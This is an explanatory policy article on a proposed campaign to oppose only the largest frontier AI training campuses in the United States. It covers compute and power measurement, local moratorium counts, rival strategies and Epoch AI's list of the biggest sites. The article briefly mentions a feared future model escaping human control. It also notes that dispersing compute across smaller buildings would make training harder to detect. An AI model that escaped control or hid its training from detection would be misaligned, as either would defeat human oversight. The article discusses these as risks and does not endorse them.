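# Opposing gigawatt-scale AI training campuses rather than data centers in general

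## Data centers, AI training and the campaigns against construction

Targeted opposition to AI training campuses is a proposed political strategy, mainly in the United States. Hundreds of American towns, cities and counties have moved to restrict the construction of data centers, mostly over power, water and noise. Some people worry instead that companies will build AI systems too capable to control. They suggest opposing only the few giant sites where companies train the most capable models, using lawful means such as hearings, permits, zoning, lawsuits, ballots and legislation.

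A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Email, bank records, hospital files and streaming video all depend on data centers, and did so long before the AI boom. A campus is several data center buildings close together under one owner or operator. The buildings usually share a power supply, so it makes sense to count a campus as one site.

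The biggest owners of data centers are hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle that own very large computing fleets and rent out much of the capacity. Their customers include shops, government agencies and AI companies. Often a developer puts up the building and secures the electricity, a hyperscaler leases the building and fills it with chips, and an AI company rents the chips. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, Axios, 2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's figure of $1 trillion in leases behind the current expansion.

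Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, own their sites. SpaceX, the parent company of the developer SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center in the world according to *AI data centers*, a set of estimates that the research group Epoch AI makes from satellite images and permits. Other developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of the data center capacity they use.

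### Training and inference

Researchers at a hypothetical company begin work on a language model by training hundreds of small models for a few hours or days each, to learn which design and mixture of text work best. They also have older models write extra training material, called synthetic data. Customers never see most of these models.

The final training run then produces the model the company will release. The model starts as a long list of random numbers, called parameters. The computers feed it text, compare its prediction of each next word fragment (a token) with the real one, and adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. This goes on for weeks across thousands of chips, which developers like to keep close together because the chips must constantly exchange their adjustments over a fast network. In a later stage, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and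 the software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. All of this is training, meaning computation that produces an AI model or makes it more capable.

Inference is running the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. Each customer's question can be processed independently and needs a small group of chips for a few seconds, so a company can spread inference over many sites. The company's engineers also use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor.

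The final training run is only one part of a developer's research compute, which is all the computing it uses to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The same chips can usually do any of this work. A cluster that trains a model in March may be used to answer customers' questions (inference) in June. A site or fleet has a mixed workload if it does training, research, inference and ordinary computing in changing proportions.

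### Measuring a site

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and one such operation is a FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models allows six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Suppose the invented model has 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The run then takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

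Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes around 4 × 10^14 FLOP. The whole training run takes as much computing as 60 billion such answers, which a service giving a billion answers a day would produce in two months. A company can therefore need many data centers for inference even if it does little training in them.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts compare sites by expressing their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would provide the same capacity. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usually used for training, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Ten thousand H100s would finish the hypothetical run in about 70 days. Five thousand chips that are twice as fast would take the same time,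 and they also count as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Utilities and planning boards measure data centers in watts. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so a megawatt matches the average draw of roughly 800 homes. A gigawatt matches that of roughly 800,000 homes, about as many as in a metropolitan area of two million people. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares with the consumption of New York state.

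People mix up two measures of a site's power. IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, and facility power adds cooling and other overhead. If the overhead is 25 percent, a campus with 800 megawatts of IT power has 1,000 megawatts of facility power, so whether it is called a "gigawatt campus" depends on which number its owner announces. An H100 with its share of the server and network needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts of IT power, so a gigawatt of IT power could run about 700,000 of them.

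Power is an imperfect proxy for computing capacity. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a limit in megawatts allows more computing every year. Epoch AI estimates that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven.

The term "hyperscale" is even looser. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research institute in New York, applies it to data centers with at least 5,000 servers. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local restrictions, applies it to campuses of 100 megawatts or more on several hundred acres. Both definitions concern only size, so a hyperscale site may never train an AI model.

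### The opposition in late 2026

Local opponents usually seek a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centers. Most moratoriums last six to twelve months and give officials time to study the effects and write permanent rules, according to Bommarito's website *Moratorium Nation* (2026). Outright bans are rarer, as Aton also found in *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

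The commissioners of DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025, when they faced a proposal for a campus on about 95 acres. They have since extended it several times, and it now runs through March 2027.

Bommarito found only a handful of moratoriums before 2024, but he dated 59 to 2025 and another 130 to the first four months of 2026. His April inventory held 222 measures in 30 states. About 207 covered data centers, and the rest dealt only with other projects such as solar farms, batteries or cryptocurrency mining. Using a later version of his survey, Davis and Olson charted 8 new data center moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. At the end of October they put the total at more than 300, but noted that construction was still proceeding rapidly nationwide.

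No official register of data center moratoriums exists, and the totals that trackers published within six weeks of each other last summer range from 54 to 632. The low figure comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, whose July report S&P Global cited. In August the National League of Cities listed at least 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The same article mentions a Georgia Tech count of almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. If that count is right, the two national lists must have missed many.

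The high figure has the opposite problem. It comes from Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, published by GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings. Its headline has 632 jurisdictions hitting "pause", but only 270 of them had adopted a moratorium and 25 more had extended one. In the rest, a council had introduced a proposal or told its staff to look into it. (An AI model sorted the meeting records into stages, and the stages add up to slightly more than 632, so some places probably appear twice.)

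Trackers also count different kinds of action together. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, reported at least 26 California measures since June, including resolutions, moratoriums and bans, both proposed and passed. The National League of Cities lists 28 local governments with ordinances on data centers, including changes to zoning rules. Adding these to a count of moratoriums raises the total, but a zoning ordinance may well allow construction under conditions. Counts can also include measures that are no longer in force. Of the 222 measures in Bommarito's April inventory, 148 were in force, 24 were pending, and 50 had lapsed or been replaced.

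Around 300 seems a safe estimate of the restrictions governments had passed by early autumn. The true number may be much higher, since Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reports almost 500 moratoriums and bans by early October. Even 500 would cover little more than 1 percent of the nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, though the places with restrictions tend to be where developers want to build.

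Some moratoriums do not last. Adhikari reports that Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued, and that Hill County, Texas, rescinded one when it faced a $100 million lawsuit.

States have moved more slowly. The Rockefeller Institute of Government found that legislators in 14 states had considered a moratorium by June 2026. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project already under way at a former mill. In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide pause by executive order, halting environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year.

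On November 3, 2026, local ballots across ten states carried 41 measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to the Ballotpedia article *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports the same overall result, with 21 of the 41 contests in Ohio.

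The two accounts differ on how many Ohio communities voted for outright bans. Trapnell names five, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because she classes bans with narrow exceptions as partial.

The result was lopsided, but nine of the 40 wins came in nonbinding advisory votes. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where a project or petition has already stirred people up, so the 41 contests are a poor sample of the country. Still, limits had won all six local votes held earlier in the year, and three more votes were due in December.

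*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that city councils kept restricting data centers after the election. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, although no developer had applied to build one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its existing pause to the end of June 2027. In Memphis, where SpaceX has its Colossus sites, the council had settled for a 135-day moratorium in October after an 18-month one failed on a 6–6 tie.

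Opponents everywhere make much the same complaints about higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise from cooling equipment and generators, and the loss of land. Bommarito adds fears for property values and resentment that large public subsidies create few permanent jobs, perhaps 50 to 150 at a hyperscale facility. Neuman (2026) writes in *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* that the dispute cuts across party lines.

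None of these complaints depends on what the computers are for. A neighbor hears the same fans whether the chips are training a model or storing photographs. The new laws mostly don't distinguish between uses either. Four Ohio communities voted in November to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of a gigawatt. Such a ban rules out a fairly modest cloud facility as well as a giant training campus.

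People concerned about advanced AI could welcome that and join in general opposition, fighting new data centers whatever their use. Or they could choose targeted opposition and fight only the campuses that train frontier models.

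## The argument for singling out frontier training campuses

Targeted opposition usually gets only a sentence or two in longer arguments about data centers, and nobody seems to have published a plan that lists the campuses or drafts the rule. Andy Masley states the idea most clearly, though he doesn't go on to recommend it. He is known for rebutting claims about AI's water and energy use, but he also worries a great deal about advanced AI. In an essay on whether the backlash against data centers helps AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI catastrophes, he estimates that frontier training happens at "maybe a dozen" campuses. He writes that a restriction on one of those would matter more than a restriction elsewhere, but that he knows of no local block that has affected one.

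Anyone who wanted to build a campaign on that observation would need five premises:

1. The danger comes mainly from creating more capable models, and much less from serving the existing ones.
2. Frontier training happens at a small number of sites that outsiders can identify.
3. Those sites differ from other data centers in ways that a campaign or a law can use.
4. Stopping one of them would slow its developer down, and wouldn't merely move the work.
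5. The people who do most of the local opposing would go along.

One of the second and third premises can be true without the other. Researchers may know from satellite images and company announcements where a developer trains its models today. But a planning board reviewing an application for next year's campus has only the developer's word for what will run there, and the developer may not have decided yet.

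Most of a campaign's practical value depends on the fourth premise. If a company can easily shift the work elsewhere, a successful campaign moves tax revenue from one county to another without delaying the model. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour accept the first premise but not this one. They write for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that could outsmart and outcompete humanity. They argue that companies unable to build in the United States would build abroad or put the money into better algorithms. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent can now be trained for about $73. Leahy and Alfour are arguing against a national ban on new data centers, but their argument is stronger against a targeted campaign, which leaves a company more places to build.

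On the fifth premise, observers disagree about why people oppose data centers. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Fortune (2026) that some people who don't live near a data center now oppose them because they think stopping data centers is the way to stop AI. Masley points to a poll that let people explain their opposition in their own words, in which very few mentioned anything like AI safety. The people Vila describes could exist and still be a small share of all opponents.

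Even if all five premises hold, they only give a reason to oppose the training campuses. The case for leaving other data centers alone also requires showing that opposing them does harm and adds little safety. Masley writes that limits on ordinary construction make AI slower, more expensive and harder to get, while the training runs he fears go on much as before. The models keep improving, and the public has less chance to see for itself what they can do. The limits also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, writes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

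Masley concludes, with considerable uncertainty, that the backlash is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety. Many of his reasons concern opposition to data centers in general. He argues that when one county rejects a project, developers can usually find another that wants it, so the backlash mostly changes where inference capacity is built. He also thinks that exaggerated environmental claims make people less willing to take AI seriously, because someone who believes that each prompt wastes a shocking amount of energy can easily believe that AI is useless and will struggle to see it as dangerous. A targeted campaign would avoid the first problem if the fourth premise is true, and could avoid the second by being honest about its reasons.

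Two of his other worries also apply to targeted opposition. He fears that a politician who backs a moratorium will get credit for doing something about AI, and that a bill on the models themselves will then seem unnecessary. Stopping a famous campus would earn at least as much credit. He also thinks people who want to govern AI are lucky that frontier models currently require a few gigantic sites, which can be detected by their heat. Pressure to spread the computing across smaller buildings would make training harder to detect. Targeted opposition would put that pressure on exactly the companies that most need watching, instead of on everybody, as general opposition does, and would reward them for looking like ordinary cloud businesses.

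Masley makes one large exception. He thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if combined with strict export controls to stop China from catching up.

In online discussions, other people worried about AI have suggested joining the local fights against data centers and adding their own demands. For example, someone with a relative on a county commission might ask her to expand the data center ban she is already drafting so that it also forbids AI companies from offering untested models in the county. The county may well lack the power to do that, but supporters of the idea don't much mind, since a legal fight would get people asking what an untested model is. A similar provision in a statewide ballot measure would reach many more voters, even if the measure lost. Skeptics reply that a local ban may only send the data center to a place where the objectors have no say over it.

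The clause is a way to spread a message, but it is far from targeted opposition because it covers what companies release and doesn't affect any training campus. A clause on what a campus owner may run there would be closer, and a county could at least base it on its ordinary authority over land use.

### Whether the danger comes from training

A finished model is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. Misuse, job loss and AI agents that do AI research all arise from running models, which is called inference. A campaign that ignores inference may therefore miss part of the danger. How much it misses depends on how much inference each of these takes.

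With the invented model from the first section, an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would generate roughly 1,000 tokens per second. An agent using this model to generate ten million tokens a day would occupy one chip for about 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than training does, so a cautious estimate might be ten times that, or a little more than one chip running around the clock.

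A criminal who wants such an agent to look for security holes in a company's software therefore needs only one or two chips, and no plausible limit on construction would keep him from getting them. Opposing inference sites would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. It makes more sense to intervene before the model exists or when a company decides who may use it.

Job loss differs in that a shortage of inference capacity could slow it, or at least raise the price of replacing people. A million of these agents, each doing one employee's work, would need about 116,000 H100s and 160 megawatts of IT power on the first estimate, or 1.6 gigawatts on the cautious one. Ten million would need 1.6 to 16 gigawatts, a noticeable share of the tens of gigawatts that AI computing draws worldwide. But blocking a training campus would not protect workers whose jobs an existing model can already do.

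Some critics of the industry consider harms of this second sort the main ones. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. (The second author is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator.) They applaud communities for debating data centers but consider opposition only a starting point. In their view, the companies want to capture the value of whole industries, from customer service to legal work, and would rather fight about buildings than about how schools and hospitals use their products. Schneier and Sanders want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computation, and the public to have its own AI systems. They also regard the companies' talk of catastrophic risk as mostly marketing, so they would probably reject the premise of a campaign that began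 with superintelligence.

AI research by AI agents is harder to classify. Running the agents is inference, but it produces a more capable model, which is the concern in the first premise. A targeted campaign covers the agents if they run at the campus where the developer trains its models, but not if they run in rented cloud space elsewhere. Opponents could respond by listing every site that does research computing of any kind, but the list would be longer and much vaguer. Leahy and Alfour also warn that as algorithms improve, existing data centers can run ever stronger models, possibly including superintelligent ones.

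Defenders of the first premise reply that all these dangers depend on someone first training the model. Until a model has the necessary abilities, criminals can't misuse them and agents can't use them to take over research. Training is also the last stage at which the danger is confined to one place. Once the run is over, the company can copy the model file to any number of sites, and thieves can try to copy it too. Leahy and Alfour report that unauthorized people gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from public release because of its skill at hacking.

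The reply is sound for future models, but it doesn't address the models already in use, which write software and answer customers today. Job loss also depends on electricity and willing employers, so the fact that it depends on training isn't enough to single training out. Training may be easier to stop because it happens in fewer places, but that point belongs to the other premises.

So the first premise fits the fear that a future model will escape human control, or will help someone build a weapon that no current model could help with, but it fits poorly with fears about unemployment or corporate power. Even people in AI safety don't all have the first kind of fear. One of the four risks Masley lists is that AI processes too complicated for people to follow will gradually come to run society, and that risk grows with every business and government office that adopts them. Purser's Asterisk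 article, citing the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the related point that governments have to assess risk where people use a model as well as in the model itself.

### The rival strategies

People who accept some version of the danger can still prefer another response, such as supporting general opposition to data centers and using it as bargaining pressure. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents it as a pause in AI development. Construction could resume once Congress had passed other laws, which according to Asterisk include government review of AI products before release, protection against job losses and higher electricity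 rates, a community veto over data centers, an end to subsidies, and requirements for union labor.

The threat is supposed to make regulation look attractive. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the White House was taking a risk by relying on very limited rules. "Plan B is Bernie at the moment," he said (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

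The best reason to oppose data centers in general is the number of people who already do. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes suburban homeowners in Missouri, conservative farmers in Michigan and teenagers in DeKalb County, Georgia, as parts of one nonpartisan movement against big technology companies. Opposing only frontier training campuses would make the demand more precise but lose many of these people. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, has many doubts about the Sanders bill, but he thinks that harnessing popular anger may be the only way to get concerns about extinction heard.

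Campaigns against data centers in general can also expect to win more often than campaigns against frontier training campuses alone. Schneier and Sanders observe that local campaigns do best against speculative, early-stage projects, many of which would never have gone ahead anyway, while well-financed, late-stage projects tend to get through. In Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000, officials voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and construction is going ahead. A campaign against only frontier training campuses would always face opponents like these, because the companies that train frontier models are among the richest customers a developer can have.

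Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that when a broad coalition negotiates a bill, the demands of groups worried about catastrophe will be dropped, because groups worried about jobs, the environment and inequality all have bigger constituencies. He expects something like a pause without the export ban, or obstacles to releasing models but no limits on what companies develop internally. For someone who accepts the first premise, that second outcome is close to the worst available, because it restricts release rather than development. Hashim agrees that safety is "a very junior partner" in the coalition, and notes that Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems like deepfakes and electricity costs.

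Bargaining also requires someone who can end the pressure. The Sanders bill would end its moratorium when the other laws pass, but local moratoriums generally have no such condition. If Congress passed an excellent law on testing frontier models, DeKalb County residents would still have the same reasons to object to a 95-acre campus, and the companies know it. A targeted campaign run by people who care mainly about AI risk could more believably offer to stop, though it would have less to threaten with.

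Brookings reports that the national bill gained relatively little traction in Congress, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium. Supporters sometimes say that a radical proposal helps by making moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only if there are moderates who share the aim, and that Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours without proposing anything milder. Targeted opposition could perhaps be the milder proposal, since it leaves hospitals and banks their data centers, but a politician would first have to take it up.

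A second alternative is to regulate the models directly. Purser calls a moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit computing, and limits computing to slow the technology. She would have Congress protect employees who report dangers and give a federal safety institute the power to evaluate frontier models. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), a reply from the left to the case for halting construction, calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and says the real challenge is democratic oversight.

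Such a rule is attractive because it applies wherever in the country a model is trained. A developer that moves its training run from Ohio to Texas escapes a county's ban but not a federal testing law. The law could also cover how companies use and sell their models, so the case for it doesn't depend on the first premise, and nobody has to work out which buildings are training campuses. A company or a rival country could still do the work abroad, so Leahy and Alfour want an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence. Countries would verify one another's compliance, and the obligations would begin only once enough of them had joined. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks such a treaty is very far off and that a single country that stayed out could become a haven for the industry.

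Domestic regulation is hard to pass. Hashim calls betting on technocratic rules with real force "optimistic, if not naive" in the current political landscape, but county commissions can act within weeks. Targeted opposition is easiest to defend as a stopgap while there is no better law, provided it doesn't use up the public attention needed to pass one.

The last alternative is not to oppose construction at all, and Leicht makes a case for it that even someone mainly worried about catastrophe could accept. He thinks AI development has gone better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress needs enormous infrastructure, so it can't suddenly leap ahead, and the companies involved are easy to track. Several private firms compete at the frontier, so no government or monopolist controls it. Democracies hold most of the supply chain. If development were stopped, it could restart under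 worse conditions, with the same talent and money regrouping in a country whose voters have no say. Masley's point about visibility supports the same conclusion, since a giant campus in Tennessee is about the easiest place to watch AI development.

Visibility helps only if someone is watching and has the power to act, so this position also depends on regulation arriving in time, as Leicht accepts. His plan starts with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then adds independent audits, and only then chooses narrow interventions to fix the problems the audits find. He thinks it could be in place within "months to years". Anyone who expects dangerous models sooner will find the plan too slow, and most of the disagreement between Leicht and the people who want to block a campus now is about that timing.

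## Which campuses would be on the list

A campaign against frontier training campuses can identify them using Epoch AI's database, which is the best public source.

### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI's researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports and satellite images, and sometimes find one by chance while studying another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a search for part of a Meta campus in Ohio led them to Amazon and Microsoft buildings nearby. From above, an AI data center looks like a warehouse with cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators and a substation.

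The cooling equipment shows roughly how much electricity the computers can use, since nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. The researchers count the units, measure the fans and estimate from manufacturers' specifications how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, they found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which they estimated could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. They divide the cooling capacity by a factor that accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power, then usually multiply that by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else to get the facility power.

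They check the result against other evidence where they can. For each building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, they settled on a facility power of 147 megawatts, based on six sources that ranged from 139 to 190. An infrared drone video of a Meta campus in August showed hot roof vents on four of a group of six buildings, while the power plant next door was running at about 69 percent of capacity.

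Computing capacity is harder to estimate. If the owner hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the company was buying about three months earlier, then works out how many the power could support. It converts them to H100-equivalents using each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. A wrong guess about the chips can change the estimate a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a revision on November 6 cut the estimated computing capacity of a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents but hardly changed the estimate of its power.

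Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a campus estimated at 1,000 megawatts probably uses roughly 700 to 1,400. Errors can be larger, as when the researchers mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

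The database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be 30 to 79 percent. This gap matters less for listing gigawatt campuses, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity is therefore probably in smaller or older buildings, or abroad. A gigawatt campus in Texas would be hard to overlook, but it is easier to be wrong about who uses it, because AI companies often keep their rental deals with hyperscalers secret.

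### The five largest sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these were the largest AI data centers in the world by IT power:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
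| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Fayetteville, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) |

The five campuses together have 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, or 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites in the database. The other 94 sites average 120 megawatts. Since the database covers a little under half of the world's AI computing, the five may have roughly 13 percent of the world total.

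The order changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first on November 6. Earlier in November, Epoch AI ranked DayOne Nusajaya, a 473-megawatt site in Malaysia, fifth.

Microsoft has been the most explicit about what its site is for. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater sites as a linked system that can support training models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. It uses "training" broadly, to include testing models and generating synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* names OpenAI as the likely beneficiary. The developer QTS built the Atlanta campus and has two more buildings under way there, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be their tenant.

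The public descriptions of the other four are vaguer. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building program, and should hold OpenAI's largest computing cluster, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a collaboration between Amazon and Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was running on a million of Amazon's chips in that three-state project. "Running" describes inference at least as well as training. Prometheus is Meta's flagship AI cluster until the larger Hyperion opens in Louisiana.

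SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* names two other users: Anthropic, which began using the site in June 2026, and Cursor, which makes tools for programmers. Opponents of this campus would therefore be opposing two frontier developers, SpaceXAI and Anthropic.

Four of the five developers usually counted as being at the frontier appear in the list. Google DeepMind does not.

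### What counts as a gigawatt

Two of the five sites exceed a gigawatt of IT power, and one of them, New Carlisle, does so by only 37 megawatts. It passed a gigawatt in October, when Epoch AI added two buildings that it assumed had started up. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* explains that this assumption is a rule of thumb based mainly on when the roofs were finished. If the buildings are not yet running, only one of the five sites exceeds a gigawatt.

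Three campuses reach a gigawatt if the measure is facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Across the whole database, overhead adds about 30 percent to IT power, which would bring Abilene to 1,070 megawatts. Adding up its eight buildings at 147 megawatts each would give 1,176 megawatts. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta stay below a gigawatt even with 40 percent overhead. Data centers rarely run at full capacity, though, and on average draw 60 to 80 percent of it, so Colossus 2 may be the only campus that qualifies if the measure is electricity actually used.

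Selecting campuses by computing capacity would produce yet another list. Colossus 2 and Abilene each have more than a million H100-equivalents, while New Carlisle has 818,000 because Amazon's chips do less computing per watt. Fairwater Atlanta has nearly as much computing capacity as New Carlisle with about 40 percent less power. A campaign against "gigawatt campuses" would therefore leave out Fairwater Atlanta, even though its owner has been the most open about the site being for training.

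Counting announced campuses makes the list look much longer, because developers often announce gigawatts they haven't built. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 megawatts announced since early 2021, the largest of them planned at several gigawatts each. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion seems reasonably likely. This excludes speculative projects, but a campus may not appear until well after the local hearings. Epoch AI notes that the local ban in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI already had a site under way, covers only future data centers.

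### Where one campus ends

Epoch AI counts AI data center buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and have the same chip owner or facility operator, even if they aren't networked together. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines weatherproof tents, rented buildings and ordinary data centers along the full length of a business park, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. One of Google's main Ohio sites is directly across the road, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* (2026), so a definition based on distance alone could count the two companies' buildings as one site.

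Google's own sites are the hardest to count. Epoch AI lists three around Columbus separately, with 303 megawatts of IT power at *Google Columbus*, 333 at *Google New Albany* and 137 at *Google Lancaster*. None is close to a gigawatt, but together they have 773 megawatts and 786,000 H100-equivalents, more than Prometheus on both measures.

The research firm SemiAnalysis groups a company's campuses into clusters, since the company can link several to train one model. Its ranking, reported in *Data Centers 2026* (2026), put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus in the top two places at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus cluster had more than a gigawatt of capacity, but only about 500 megawatts for AI and the rest for ordinary cloud computing. Its Omaha cluster included sites across the state line in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI counts the Omaha site by itself,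 and *Google Omaha* lists its capacity as 237 megawatts, rising to 395 in 2028.

SemiAnalysis's definition is better for judging what Google can train, but Epoch AI's is closer to what a local government can stop. Google's Ohio cluster lies in three counties, so no county board could refuse the whole cluster, and each would see a medium-sized data center that might mostly serve cloud customers. Opponents who used Epoch AI's definition and opposed only the largest sites would leave Google alone while fighting its competitors. If they used SemiAnalysis's instead, they would have to oppose hundreds of megawatts of ordinary cloud computing, which targeted opposition is supposed to spare.

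Other companies' sites raise the same problem. OpenAI's next Texas campus, Shackelford, is 20 kilometers from Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Epoch AI counts it separately, but the two together would have 2.2 gigawatts. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* combines SpaceXAI's two Memphis-area sites, which together have about 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity. Some of the gas turbines for Colossus 2 are across the border in Mississippi, so a single campus can depend on permits from two states. SpaceXAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

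### How fast the list grows

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center by IT power in August 2024 was Google's site in Papillion, near Omaha, with 237 megawatts. In June 2025 the largest was New Carlisle, with 398 megawatts, and Colossus 2 now has more than three times that. This growth roughly matches the ten-month doubling described earlier.

In August 2024, a limit of 230 megawatts would have been just low enough to cover one site, Papillion. Today it would cover at least twelve, including the Malaysian one, whose user Epoch AI doesn't name, and three of the Google sites around Columbus and Omaha.

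A limit of one gigawatt will age in the same way. By Epoch AI's projections, at least seven sites will exceed a gigawatt of IT power once they are complete:

| Site | Projected IT power (MW) | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |
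| OpenAI Stargate Shackelford | 1,400 | not given |
| Prometheus | 1,022 | 2028 |

Counting by computing capacity makes the list longer. If Epoch AI's projections from this year are right, about a dozen American sites will have more than a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 or soon after, up from two today.

The record may grow more slowly than before. Doubling every ten months would bring it to about 2.5 gigawatts by the fall of 2027, but the biggest project in the database, Fairwater Wisconsin, should not reach 2.26 gigawatts until the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the campus at 369 megawatts so far. Somebody could still build a larger campus that isn't in the database yet. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power ranged from one to 3.6 years.

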